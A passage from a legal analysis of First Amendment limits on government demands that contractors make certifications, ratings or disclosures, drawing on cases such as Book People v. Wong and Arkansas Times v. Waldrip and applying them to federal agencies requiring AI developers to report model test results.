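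The manufacturers had a good precedent in their favour. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit had rejected the National Labor Relations Board's attempt to make most private employers, with or without federal contracts, post a nearly identical notice. But that ruling rested on a labour statute protecting employers' speech, although the court used First Amendment cases to interpret it. The trial court in *Perez* concluded that the earlier ruling did not decide the constitutional question about contractors.

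The decision was a final judgment, but it came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. Its reasoning also depends heavily on the label. If a vendor must publish a statement under its own name, rather than post a government notice, readers have no reason to think the government wrote it.

### The promise not to boycott Israel

A court upheld a different kind of condition in *Arkansas Times LP v. Mark Waldrip* (2022). Arkansas barred public bodies from signing most contracts with a company unless it certified that it was not boycotting Israel and would not do so during the contract. The *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper that had a contract with a public college, sued after refusing to sign the certification, which it had to give to the college, not to its readers.

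The newspaper lost in the trial court and won before three appeals judges. Ten active judges of the Eighth Circuit then reheard the case together and ruled for the state, with one dissent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the newspaper's appeal, so the ruling stands (Bernstein 2024, *Arkansas Times LP v. Waldrip and the Right to Boycott*). It binds federal trial courts in the seven states of the Eighth Circuit.

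The majority first interpreted Arkansas's definition of a boycott, which included refusals to deal and "other actions" intended to limit commercial relations with Israel. The newspaper feared that "other actions" included protests and editorials. The majority read the phrase to cover only commercial decisions, because the examples listed before it were commercial and state law favours interpretations that keep a statute constitutional.

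That reading largely decided the case. The court reasoned that a company's decision not to buy something is not speech by itself, because an observer cannot tell from it why the company made that choice. The newspaper remained free to criticise Israel or the law. The judges acknowledged the Supreme Court's statement in *FAIR* that compelled statements of fact, like compelled opinions, can raise First Amendment problems. But they considered the certification a factual disclosure that helped the state check compliance with a rule about conduct and did not make the newspaper publicly endorse a message.

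Judge Kelly, who dissented, thought the phrase "other actions" could cover posting anti-Israel signs, donating to a campaign or encouraging others to boycott. If so, the company would be certifying that it had not engaged in protected speech. Her objection seems strong given the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and a newspaper deciding whether to sign would reasonably worry about it.

Before *Waldrip*, trial judges in Kansas, Arizona and Texas had taken a different view of similar laws, temporarily blocking state bans on doing business with companies that boycotted Israel. Legislatures then narrowed those laws, for example by exempting self-employed people. *Waldrip* remains the best appellate support for requiring a factual certification to a buyer, but a developer outside the Eighth Circuit could ask its local court not to follow it.

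The comparison with AI is also imperfect. The certification was valid because the state could regulate the conduct it described. An agency that asks for test results may want to learn about the product rather than regulate the vendor's conduct. In that case, it would have to justify the disclosure by its need for the information, because it could not call the disclosure incidental to a conduct rule.

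### Reporting labour-law violations

In *Associated Builders and Contractors of Southeast Texas v. Rung* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas blocked a disclosure condition closer to ordinary purchasing. President Obama had ordered companies bidding for larger federal contracts to report their recent labour-law violations. Officials would consider the reports when deciding whether a company was responsible enough to receive a contract, and some of the information would become public.

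The government had an obvious reason to ask, since a company's record of underpaying or endangering workers may help predict how it will perform a contract. But companies also had to report findings they were still contesting. *Impact of Conflict Minerals Ruling Begins to Be Seen*, a post on the corporate-law blog The Race to the Bottom, quotes the judge's concern that arbitration decisions and civil rulings, including preliminary injunctions, could still change on appeal. She concluded that the order compelled contractors to speak publicly on controversial matters in a way that hurt their reputations. She drew on a D.C. Circuit decision that treated controversial information as a reason to review a corporate disclosure rule more closely.

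The judge also found that federal labour laws preempted the rule, according to vLex's *Portions Of Fair Pay And Safe Workplaces Regulations And Guidance Preliminarily Enjoined*. She could therefore have blocked it without relying on the First Amendment. She left in force the programme's separate requirement that contractors give workers information about their pay. Workers could check that information against their own wages, and providing it did not require a company to announce an accusation against itself.

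*Rung* is fairly weak authority because the case never got past a preliminary injunction. Akin Gump's *Federal Court Temporarily Enjoins Parts of the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces* explains that the builders and a security-industry group sued on October 7, 2016. The judge issued the injunction 17 days later, on October 24. Congress repealed the rule in March 2017, which ended the dispute before an appeals court could review her decision.

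The case would help an AI developer most if an agency demanded public reports of unproven allegations, such as a competitor's complaint that a model had broken into its systems. It would help less against a demand for the developer's own test reports, even if they were unflattering or scientifically disputed, because the developer would be describing its own findings and the agency could keep the reports confidential.

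### Disclosing ties to the NRA

The ordinance in *National Rifle Association v. City of Los Angeles* (2019) required less information than the rule in *Rung*. In February 2019 the city began requiring companies seeking its contracts to disclose any contracts with the NRA, a gun-rights group, and any sponsorship of it. A company could comply with a short factual statement to the city, and the ordinance did not formally disqualify companies with NRA ties.

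A federal trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against the ordinance in December 2019. The ordinance included criticism of the NRA's political influence, and its main sponsor had been openly hostile to the group. The judge concluded that the city was probably trying to suppress the NRA's speech by discouraging companies from dealing with it. A company that wanted city business would have a reason to cut its ties with the NRA, even if the city never told it to.

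The city repealed the ordinance early the next year, so the court never issued a final ruling on its validity. The court's reasoning is still useful because it went against the ordinance even though the required information was factual, easy to provide and addressed to the buyer. The answers would have done little to help the city judge whether a company could repair a road or supply computers, but they would have identified companies linked to a political opponent.

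An agency could create the same problem with an AI questionnaire. Whether a developer has tested the product for cyberattack skills is relevant to buying it, but asking whether the developer has funded groups that campaign for or against AI regulation would look much more like the Los Angeles ordinance.

### Certifications about diversity programmes

The largest recent dispute over contractor certifications began on January 21, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14173. The order requires contractors and grant recipients to certify that they do not run diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate federal anti-discrimination law. They must also agree that compliance with that law is material to the government's payment decisions, an agreement that would help a plaintiff in a False Claims Act case.

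As written, the certification requires companies only to confirm that they obey existing law. Its opponents argued that nobody could be sure which diversity programmes the administration considered illegal. A company might shut down lawful training, or stop talking about diversity, to avoid defending its interpretation in an expensive fraud case.

A federal judge in Maryland accepted much of this argument in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* and issued a preliminary injunction in February 2025. The Fourth Circuit suspended the injunction the following month and vacated it in February 2026. It reasoned that the provision's text covers only programmes that are already illegal, and that the First Amendment doesn't give anyone a right to break anti-discrimination law. Because the court considered only the text, a contractor can still sue if an agency uses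 the provision against lawful speech.

In April 2025 a judge in Chicago reached the opposite result, temporarily blocking the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against Chicago Women in Trades, a non-profit that prepares women for skilled manual jobs. He was troubled that the certification covered all of a recipient's programmes, including those it ran without federal money, and that the government had not explained what would be illegal. The ruling follows the reasoning of *Alliance for Open Society*. In May 2025, however, a judge in Washington, D.C., refused to block the provision in a case brought by the National Urban League.

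These rulings were preliminary, so the dispute over the certification is unsettled. Tillipman reports that the government added a more specific clause for contractors in 2026, and that the two measures have led to litigation over what the government can demand as a condition of federal business.

The disagreement is mainly about how to read the certification. It resembles the statement in *Waldrip* if it means only "we obey the law", since the government can regulate the conduct, but it starts to resemble the pledge in *Alliance for Open Society* if it effectively means "we accept the administration's view of diversity". An agency buying AI could invite the same dispute by asking vendors to certify that a model is "safe" without defining the word. A vendor can certify far more confidently that it ran a named test, because officials might later interpret "safe" differently, with triple damages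 at stake.

### Anthropic's suit over its supply-chain designation

Anthropic's litigation is the only one of these disputes involving a frontier AI developer, but it isn't about compelled disclosure. The company sued in March 2026 over the Defense Department's supply chain risk designation and President Trump's government-wide ban. Both followed its refusal to drop restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

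Anthropic claims that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public position on how the military should use AI. This claim does not depend on whether any agency asked the company for a test report. Anthropic's case is closer to that of Umbehr, the trash hauler who lost his contract after criticising officials. The company has to connect the government's action to protected speech, and the government can respond that it acted for other reasons.

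The government described the matter as a disagreement about contract terms. That could plausibly explain a decision to buy from another company, since a military customer can reasonably refuse a product that its supplier won't let it use as it wants. It's harder to see why the same disagreement would require unrelated agencies to stop using Claude, or make the developer a security threat.

In late March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the designation and the government-wide ban, finding that Anthropic was likely to succeed on its retaliation claim. The injunction still allowed the government to choose another supplier. Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn a designation made under a different statute, and in April that court declined to suspend that designation while the case continued. Both decisions were interim, and the D.C. Circuit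 based its decision largely on the balance of harms in the meantime.

The case could still affect disclosure conditions indirectly. If an agency asked for a risk rating and then cancelled a contract because the vendor had publicly criticised the rating scale, the vendor could bring a retaliation claim even if the original request was lawful. A challenge to the request would depend on what the vendor was required to say and why the agency needed it, while the retaliation claim would depend on why the agency cancelled the contract.

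### What separates the conditions that survived

The cases about required statements do not follow a simple pattern.

| Condition | Who received the statement | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a government notice about labour rights (*Perez*) | The contractor's employees | Upheld | Final judgment of a trial court |
| Certify that the company does not boycott Israel (*Waldrip*) | The public body buying from it | Upheld | Final; the Supreme Court declined review |
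| Adopt a policy against prostitution (*Alliance for Open Society*) | The funding agency | Unconstitutional | Supreme Court decision |
| Report labour-law violations, including contested ones (*Rung*) | Federal buyers and, in part, the public | Blocked | Preliminary; Congress repealed the rule |
| Disclose ties to the NRA (*NRA v. Los Angeles*) | The city | Blocked | Preliminary; the city repealed the ordinance |
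| Certify that no diversity programme breaks the law | The agency | Courts disagree | Preliminary rulings |

Confidentiality helps the government defend a speech condition but isn't enough on its own. The certification in *Waldrip* went only to the buyer, and the court relied on the newspaper not having to endorse anything publicly. But the pledge in *Alliance for Open Society* also went to an agency, and it failed because the organisation would have to follow it in all its work. Confidentiality protects a vendor's reputation, but the vendor must still declare a belief.

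A disclosure condition can fail in court even if it asks only for facts. The NRA ordinance did ask for facts, but the judge blocked it because the city seemed to want them to hurt a political opponent. In *Rung*, someone had in fact made a finding against the company, but the finding might have been wrong. The government is in a stronger position when the vendor can establish the fact from its own records and the answer doesn't reveal the vendor's political associations.

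When required information relates to the purchase, the government has a reason to ask for it. That connection seems to help in court without being decisive, and courts have applied it unevenly. The labour notices in *Perez* had only a loose connection to what contractors were selling, but the court upheld them because the government was plainly the speaker. In *Rung*, the government had a much better practical reason to want the information and still lost.

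The conditions differ most clearly in whether they make an organization take the government's side. The manufacturers in *Perez* could post a reply next to the notice, and the newspaper in *Waldrip* could criticise the boycott law in its pages, but the health groups in *Alliance for Open Society* could not contradict their pledge without looking dishonest. The NRA ordinance pressed companies to cut ties with the NRA because of its views, though it did not dictate a message.

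These rulings favour AI purchasing conditions that ask for specific facts about the product, keep the answers confidential, state how the agency will use them, and let the vendor explain its disagreement. The support is indirect, because none of the six conditions required a seller to test or rate its product. A Texas law that required booksellers to rate the books they sold to schools is a closer comparison.

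## The Texas book-rating case and the argument that a customer may ask

In 2023 the Texas legislature passed the Restricting Explicit and Adult-Designated Educational Resources Act (READER) to keep sexual material out of public-school libraries. The law set standards for the books school districts could hold and required booksellers to rate their own books before selling to schools. Two Texas bookstores, three trade associations and a legal-defence group sued over the rating requirement. In January 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled for them in *Book People v. Wong*. The booksellers were in much the same position as an AI vendor facing requests C and D, since they had to judge their own products publicly and accept the state's corrections.

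### How the rating system worked

A bookseller had to put each book in one of three categories. A "sexually relevant" book described or depicted sexual conduct, and a "sexually explicit" book did so in a patently offensive way. Everything else got "no rating", including material directly related to the required curriculum. Texas law defines "patently offensive" as so offensive that it affronts "current community standards of decency". READER did not specify which community's standards applied, and PEN America (2026), a writers' organisation that supports the booksellers, points out that Texas has more than 1,200 school districts.

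To decide whether a book was patently offensive, the bookseller had to consider how graphic its depictions were, whether they dominated the book or recurred, and whether a reasonable person would find that the material intentionally pandered to, titillated or shocked the reader. The bookseller then had to weigh these factors against each other in the full context of the book, with no formula in the statute for doing so.

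Schools could not buy books rated "sexually explicit" and had to remove any they already owned. The bookseller had to issue a recall. Students needed a parent's written consent to take a "sexually relevant" book out of the library.

Before selling a school anything new, a bookseller also had to rate any books still in "active use" that it had previously sold to schools, although it had no way of knowing which ones those were. Blue Willow Bookshop estimated that rating would cost between $200 and $1,000 per book, and between $4 million and $500 million for its past sales. The width of the second range suggests the shop was largely guessing, but even $4 million was nearly four times its annual sales of just over $1 million.

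The Texas Education Agency, which oversees the state's public schools, had to post each bookseller's list of ratings on its website. It could review any rating and send the bookseller a "corrected" one, which the bookseller had 60 days to adopt. If the bookseller refused, the agency would add it to a public list of non-compliant vendors, and school districts could no longer buy any library material from it. A bookseller could get off the list only by adopting the agency's rating, and could not appeal.

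### Texas's claim that the ratings were its own speech

A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against the rating system in September 2023. On appeal, a unanimous three-judge panel upheld the injunction against the state's education commissioner in *Book People, Incorporated v. Wong*, written by Judge Willett (2024). The panel ordered the claims dismissed against two other officials, whose job was to set the library standards. It found that the booksellers were likely to succeed because they wanted to stay silent about which books suited children, and READER made them speak or lose their school business.

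Texas argued that the ratings were government speech. The First Amendment does not stop a government from choosing its own message, so this defence would have ended the case had it succeeded. Courts decide who is speaking by considering the history of that kind of expression, who the public is likely to think is speaking, and how much the government controls the content.

On history, Texas pointed to ratings on films and video games and to warnings on cigarettes. Willett replied that film and game companies submit to ratings voluntarily, and that the government writes the cigarette warnings itself and limits them to facts. On public perception, the state's lawyers had given conflicting accounts of how the website would look, but they had conceded in the trial court that each list would appear under the bookseller's name so that schools would know whom they could buy from. The panel concluded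 that readers would attribute a rating to the bookseller. The labour notice in *Perez*, by contrast, carried the Labor Department's name and seal.

Texas also argued that it controlled the message because the agency could correct ratings. But the agency could choose never to review a list, and if it did issue a correction, the bookseller still had to adopt the new rating as its own. The power to correct ratings gave Texas its greatest control over the content, but it did not make Texas the apparent speaker.

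### The government-operations exception

Texas next argued that people have no right to withhold information the government needs for its essential functions. The idea goes back to *Barnette*, the flag-salute case, in which a concurring justice accepted that the government may compel people to give evidence in court.

In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit applied the exception to a tax form that required a lawyer to identify clients who had paid him large sums in cash. The court reasoned that the form made him give the government information he already had, not spread a message he disagreed with. In *United States v. Arnold* (2014), the Fifth Circuit followed *Sindel* and upheld the requirement that convicted sex offenders register where they live. In 2000, a federal trial court in Texas had applied the exception to census questions.

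*Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) concerned a business's own commercial information. The D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court stressed that the manager had to disclose them only to the commission. It declined to decide whether publishing them later would be lawful, because the commission might still keep them confidential.

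In each of these cases, someone had to report facts they already knew or could easily look up, such as a client's name, a home address or a list of shares. Secrecy helps the government but doesn't seem essential, because much of the information in sex-offender registries is public.

The panel in *Book People* noted that there was little precedent on the exception. It assumed for the sake of argument that rating school library books could be an essential government operation, but rejected the defence because READER required booksellers to weigh several factors in context, which went beyond "demographic or similar factual information". The panel therefore did not decide whether an ordinary government purchase is an essential operation, and an agency that wants to use the exception for a purely factual question would still have to establish that it is.

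### The comparison with a nutrition label

Finally, Texas argued that the ratings were commercial speech and that the lenient *Zauderer* test applied. It said that a rating described a book's contents, much as a nutrition label does for food, without judging whether the book was appropriate for children.

The panel assumed that the ratings were commercial speech but found them neither factual nor uncontroversial. A nutrition label reports a measured quantity, while READER's ratings depended on how a bookseller balanced several factors against a community's standards. As evidence of controversy, Willett cited a state representative's testimony that the law might require vendors to ban a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel. The panel said much less about controversy than about the judgment the ratings required, and it did not define what makes a disclosure controversial.

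This was enough to uphold the injunction, so the panel did not decide whether READER was also too vague. Texas also argued on appeal, citing *Rust v. Sullivan*, that it could decide how to spend public money on library books and could consider their sexual content when doing so. The panel held that Texas had forfeited this argument by not making it in the trial court. As a result, the 2024 ruling contains no real answer to the state's claim that it was only setting terms for its own purchases.

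### Judge Ho's dissent

In April 2024 the full Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight against rehearing the case, in *Book People, Incorporated v. Wong* (2024). Judge James Ho dissented and took up the argument that the panel had not considered. Only four of the other seven judges who had voted for rehearing joined his dissent, so the close vote doesn't mean that eight judges thought READER was constitutional.

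Ho argued that READER did not compel anyone to say anything. Shoppers often question a merchant before deciding whether to buy, and in his view Texas was doing the same. "The business can decline to respond, and the consumer can decline to purchase," he wrote. He called this "consumer speech".

Ho also objected that the panel had cited no case applying the compelled-speech doctrine to a government asking questions as a potential customer. The cases it relied on, such as *Barnette*, involved governments regulating people. He added that schools may already remove vulgar books from their libraries, and that states have a strong interest in shielding children from sexual material.

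Ho was right about the panel's citations. But the Supreme Court had already applied the doctrine to a funding condition in *Alliance for Open Society*, a case neither he nor the panel discussed. *Umbehr*, the trash hauler's case, also established that the First Amendment limits a government acting as a customer. A government buyer gets more deference than a regulator, so Ho's distinction matters, but it can't settle the case by itself.

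The law professor Eugene Volokh reaches a similar view, more tentatively, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can the Government Say*. He sees nothing in the panel's reasoning that limits it to books, and gives the example of Texas asking a software maker to explain why a new version is better before deciding whether to upgrade. The answer would be an opinion rather than a "purely factual and uncontroversial" statement, but Volokh thinks the state may insist on it.

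His example is a serious problem for a broad reading of *Book People*. Proposals for government contracts are full of bidders' opinions about their own products, and it would be strange if officials violated the Constitution by asking for them. One plausible distinction is that a company explaining the merits of its software chooses its own words and wants the buyer to hear them, whereas READER supplied the labels, and the labels counted against the seller's own books. The panel did not draw this distinction, though, and a vendor may also have to answer unflattering questions in an ordinary sale.

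### Where READER went beyond a customer's question

The duty to adopt corrections fits Ho's comparison worst. A customer who doubts a seller's answer can ignore it or shop elsewhere, but doesn't normally make the seller repeat the customer's opinion as its own. Under READER, a bookseller that refused to change one rating could lose the right to sell schools any library book, including those whose ratings nobody disputed. Ho's dissent doesn't mention this duty. Volokh accepts that the duty might be improper, and asks why the agency couldn't have posted its own rating and sent it to libraries.

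Publication is also unusual, since a customer normally wants an answer for its own use. Texas would have put the answers on a public website, where PEN America expects parents, teachers and librarians well beyond Texas to use them. The labels made no allowance for age, so the parents of an eight-year-old and a sixteen-year-old would see the same warning. A defender of the law could fairly reply to the complaint about reputation that booksellers would know about publication in advance and could decide whether school sales were worth it. Even so, publication makes the rating look more like a statement to the public than an answer to a buyer.

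READER made every new sale to Texas schools depend on booksellers rating, without pay, the books they had already sold. Customers do sometimes ask about goods they have already bought, for instance when they hear that a part may be faulty, but the schools had bought these books without any agreement about ratings. Ho acknowledged that the law covered past sales, but calling it a question "prior to the sale" doesn't explain why a bookseller should have to rate a book that a school bought years earlier.

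A private customer who dislikes a merchant's answer can withdraw only their own business, but the Texas legislature could withdraw the business of every school district in the state, even districts happy to buy unrated books. The education commissioner could investigate and sanction a district that bought from a listed vendor. Texas argued that it could enforce the law only against districts, and the panel answered that coercing the booksellers' customers was enough to let the booksellers sue.

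Volokh replies that, under the federal Constitution, a state and its school districts count as one government, so Texas was still a single buyer. His reply doesn't address how much pressure that buyer could apply. Blue Willow made about 20 percent of its sales to schools or through related author visits and festivals. How this affects the legal analysis is uncertain, because the Supreme Court refused in *O'Hare* to make a contractor's protection depend on how much it needed government business.

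### The final judgment

*Book People v. Wong* went back to the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, where Texas argued that public schools were just "consumers with important questions". On October 21, 2025, Judge Alan Albright rejected that argument and permanently blocked the rating system.

Albright found that READER regulated bookselling rather than just setting the state's preferences as a buyer. Citing *Perry* and *Umbehr*, he held that it imposed an unconstitutional condition because booksellers had to give up their right not to speak in order to do any business with public schools. Texas had said that a bookseller who disagreed with a correction could look for "more agreeable clientele". Albright answered that the state could not withhold school business on that basis.

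He objected both to the ratings that booksellers had to produce and to the corrections they had to accept. He described the corrections more harshly than the panel had. On his reading, the agency could publish its own rating as part of the bookseller's list, whereas the panel had said that the bookseller must issue the corrected rating. Either way, the public would see the state's opinion under the bookseller's name.

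His answer to the customer argument is brief. He did not explain when a buyer's question turns into regulation or apply the balancing test from *Umbehr*. A court that wanted to protect ordinary questions to vendors could accept his result without accepting that every required opinion is unconstitutional.

Albright also found the law too vague. He counted sixteen steps a bookseller had to follow to rate a book, and noted that the agency's own representative could not clearly define terms such as "active use". This part of the ruling could help sellers of other products, because a buyer's labels for software can be just as poorly defined. He also held that READER was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning it blocked expression in advance without prompt review by a court. This holding would be harder to apply to goods that are not themselves a form of expression.

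Albright wrote in the judgment that Texas could still rate the books itself and restrict what schools buy, within constitutional limits. He refused to block the separate provisions that define "sexually explicit" and use the term in the library standards. Texas therefore kept much of its control over school purchases, but it would have to pay its own staff to read the books.

### The features that seem to have decided the case

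The panel rejected each of Texas's defences because booksellers had to weigh several factors and use judgment to rate a book. It found that rating books was not a clerical task that booksellers performed for the state, and that the ratings fell outside the government-operations exception and were not factual disclosures. If READER had only required booksellers to say whether a book contained photographs, Texas would have had a much better case.

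The government-speech defence probably failed mainly because the ratings would be attributed to the bookseller. Even so, Texas could not necessarily have demanded the same ratings in confidence. The panel's discussion of the other two defences did not depend on publication, and the pledge requirement in *Alliance for Open Society* failed even though the organisations gave the pledge only to an agency. Still, a confidential rating would have removed the risk that parents would mistake the state's view for the bookseller's, and *Full Value Advisors* suggests that some judges would give that weight.

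The correction duty made READER look worse, but the panel's ruling did not depend on it. Volokh reads the opinion as also covering the booksellers' original ratings, which seems right because the panel treated the two duties as separate ways of compelling speech. A law without the correction duty would probably still have failed before these three judges, though it might have had a better chance with a judge who shared Volokh's doubts.

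The panel used the past sales mostly to show that the booksellers faced serious costs and could therefore sue. It did not say that asking about those sales made the ratings unconstitutional, and it said little about the state's purchasing power when it discussed the First Amendment. Neither the questions about past sales nor the state's role as a buyer is therefore a safe basis for predicting another case.

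### The pending appeal and *Little v. Llano County*

Texas filed a notice of appeal two days after the final judgment, according to the Authors Guild (2025), one of the plaintiffs. The state now describes itself as a "marketplace participant" gathering information from vendors. PEN America replied in a May 2026 brief that the ratings are subjective opinions about literature, and that readers might even think the books' authors had approved them.

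A new Fifth Circuit panel heard the case on December 3, 2026. Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Hesitant To Greenlight Texas Book Rating Law*, reports that the judges pressed Texas on how the law fits with the First Amendment and said the state seemingly plans to compel speech. The panel had not ruled as of early December and could still rule for Texas despite its sceptical questions.

Fifth Circuit panels normally follow earlier panels' published legal rulings, so Texas may struggle to revive its claim that the ratings were factual or were its own speech. The customer argument is less settled. Texas had forfeited its argument about public spending in the first appeal, but this time it raised both points before the trial judge. A decision could therefore answer Ho directly, which the first panel did not do.

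Judges in the circuit have been more receptive to app ratings. In June 2026 a different panel let Texas enforce, while an appeal continued, a law that requires app stores to show parents the age ratings developers give their apps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas Age Verification / Parental Consent Requirements for App Stores Likely Constitutional* (2026) quotes the panel's view that the law regulated commercial speech at most and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Two judges on that panel, Smith and Oldham, had voted to rehear *Book People*. The decision is preliminary, and it doesn't settle what a government buyer may demand, because the app law regulates private sales.

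*Little v. Llano County*, which the full Fifth Circuit decided on May 23, 2025, may also help Texas. Llano County had removed 17 books from its public library after complaints about their contents. The court ruled for the county 10 to 7, as Yona reports in *Fifth Circuit Rules Removing Books In Public Libraries Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. The court held that library users cannot challenge a library's choice of books by claiming a right to receive information.

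The lead opinion in the Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* also described a library's decisions about its collection as government speech. It is less clear whether a majority of the judges joined that part. The law firm Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies to Public Library Book* (2025) treats it as a holding of the court, but Reason's *Texas Can't Force Book Vendors To Rate Books According to Sexual Content* (2025) calls it the view of a plurality. If fewer than half the judges joined that part, later panels do not have to follow it.

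Even if the whole opinion is binding, *Little* concerns a library's own choice of books. It would help Texas defend the alternative Albright suggested, in which state officials rate books and keep some out of schools. Texas could try to extend *Little* by arguing that asking vendors for ratings is just part of choosing the collection. But the first panel found that readers would attribute those ratings to the booksellers, and nothing in *Little* suggests otherwise.

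## Court rulings on disclosure laws outside purchasing

If the Fifth Circuit agrees that Texas was only questioning vendors as a customer, it may not have to choose among the three First Amendment tests. If a court instead treats a purchasing condition as compelled speech, the choice of test could decide the case. Courts have mostly worked out how to make that choice in challenges to laws that cover whole industries, including meat, social media and prescription drugs.

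Rulings on general disclosure laws are useful to a government buyer partly because of *FAIR*, the Supreme Court case about military recruiters on campus. The Court reasoned that a funding condition can't be unconstitutional if the government could impose the same duty directly. A disclosure requirement that would survive as a general law should therefore survive as a contract term. But a court might strike down a disclosure law for a whole industry and still let an agency ask for the same information about a product it is buying.

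### *NIFLA* and the meaning of "uncontroversial"

Courts once applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures required of businesses. Sokhansanj and Arnold attribute much of the change to *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), in which the Supreme Court gave new weight to the requirement that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial".

California required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to post a notice telling patients that state programmes offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortions. The notice was accurate, but the Court held, five to four, that the centres would probably win their First Amendment challenge. Justice Thomas declined to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because one of those services was abortion,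 which he called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

The Court also rejected a plainer notice, which unlicensed centres had to use to tell patients that they were not licensed medical facilities. California had not shown that patients were confused, and its rules made some centres repeat the notice in many languages, even in their advertisements. The Court found the requirement unduly burdensome even if *Zauderer* applied. A law requiring a short factual statement can therefore fail if the government can't explain why the statement is needed.

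*NIFLA* did not define "uncontroversial". The word might exclude only disclosures that draw a company into a heated moral or political argument, or any statement whose accuracy experts dispute. The majority said it did not question established health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Breyer, dissenting, worried that the majority's reasoning would still put many ordinary disclosure laws at risk, because nearly all of them require someone to make a particular statement.

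Requiring a frontier developer to disclose its test results would avoid Thomas's first objection, because the results describe the developer's own product. It is harder to predict how a court would apply his second objection, which concerns controversial topics. People disagree fiercely about how dangerous AI is, but disagreement about diet has not made mandatory calorie counts unconstitutional.

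### Meat labels and conflict minerals

The D.C. Circuit had already issued conflicting rulings on factual disclosures before *NIFLA*. In *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), the full court upheld a rule requiring meat labels to name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies argued that *Zauderer* covered only disclosures that correct misleading advertising. The court disagreed and accepted other reasons for the labels, including consumers' interest in where food comes from and the need to trace outbreaks of food-borne illness. The companies did not dispute that the labels would be accurate.

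The same court ruled the other way on conflict minerals in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. Congress wanted companies to investigate whether they used gold, tin, tantalum or tungsten that financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule required some companies to say in their reports and on their websites that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free".

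A panel struck down that statement in April 2014, three months before the meat ruling. After that ruling, it reconsidered the case and reached the same result in August 2015, by two votes to one. The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels, and added that the statement would have failed the test anyway. In its view, the requirement made a company tell consumers that its product was ethically tainted and accept moral responsibility for a war. Most of the rule survived, including the duty to investigate supply chains.

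The SEC argued that "DRC conflict free" was factual because the statute defined it. The majority answered that, by that reasoning, the government could make companies repeat almost any slogan by defining it first. An agency with its own scale of AI risk could face the same objection, because defining "high risk" precisely would not necessarily make the label factual. The majority suggested in 2014 that the government could instead compile its own list of affected products from what companies reported. Judge Albright suggested a similar alternative to Texas when he struck down the book ratings.

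The two cases are more consistent than their outcomes suggest, because a "born in Canada" label reports a fact about the meat, while the conflict-minerals statement used an accusatory phrase that the companies would not have chosen. The conflict-minerals majority's other reason, that *Zauderer* doesn't apply outside advertising and labels, is less persuasive. Judge Srinivasan pointed out in dissent that it would be strange to review a statement more strictly in one annual report than on every package.

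### Warnings about disputed science

Safety disclosures often concern risks that experts are still debating. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that required phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court acknowledged disagreement about the danger but thought the warning did not force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy.

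Later panels of the same court treated scientific disagreement as controversy. In 2022 the court considered cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some fried, roasted and baked foods. Studies had linked acrylamide to cancer in laboratory animals, but bodies such as the American Cancer Society did not consider it a significant cancer risk for humans. Broggi (2022), in *This Blog Post May Cause Cancer In California*, explains that the warning failed all three parts of *Zauderer*. The court found it controversial because it took a side in a genuine scientific debate, and misleading because it overstated what scientists knew.

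In 2023 the court also ruled against a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. The majority in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* applied intermediate scrutiny and found that California had less burdensome ways to spread its message than making companies do it. Judge Schroeder dissented, objecting that the majority relied on *NIFLA*, an abortion case, to decide a dispute about product safety, a subject on which the Supreme Court had given no guidance.

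The government's position is weaker if it presents someone else's opinion as fact. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas blocked a state law requiring warnings on foods with certain ingredients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose brief supported the challengers, reports in *American Beverage Association v. Paxton* (2026) that the label claimed to represent the views of regulators in four foreign jurisdictions and that the judge refused to apply *Zauderer*.

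These rulings make a required general warning, such as "this model could help terrorists build a weapon," hard to defend, because scientists disagree about how much help models give. A required test report is easier to defend, because a statement such as "the model answered 67 percent of the questions correctly" can be true whether or not the test predicts real-world danger.

### Reports on content moderation and children's safety

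The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, and eight other western states. Since 2024 it has ruled on several laws that require companies to report to a state or the public.

| Required report | Who would receive it | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| How social media companies define and handle categories such as hate speech (*X Corp.*, 2024) | The state, which would publish it | Blocked | Preliminary |
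| Risks of online services to children (*NetChoice*, 2024) | The state, in confidence | Blocked | Preliminary |
| Drug prices, costs and reasons for increases (*Stolfi*, 2025) | The state, which publishes most of it | Upheld | Decided on the merits; petition to the Supreme Court |
| Emissions from a company's operations and purchased energy (*Sanchez*, 2026) | The state and the public | Allowed | Preliminary |
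| Other indirect emissions (*Sanchez*) | The state and the public | Likely unconstitutional | Preliminary |
| Climate-related financial risk (*Sanchez*) | The public | Likely unconstitutional | Preliminary |

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined categories including hate speech, extremism and misinformation. They also had to report statistics on the posts they flagged in each category. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counted at least 161 separate disclosures in the original law.

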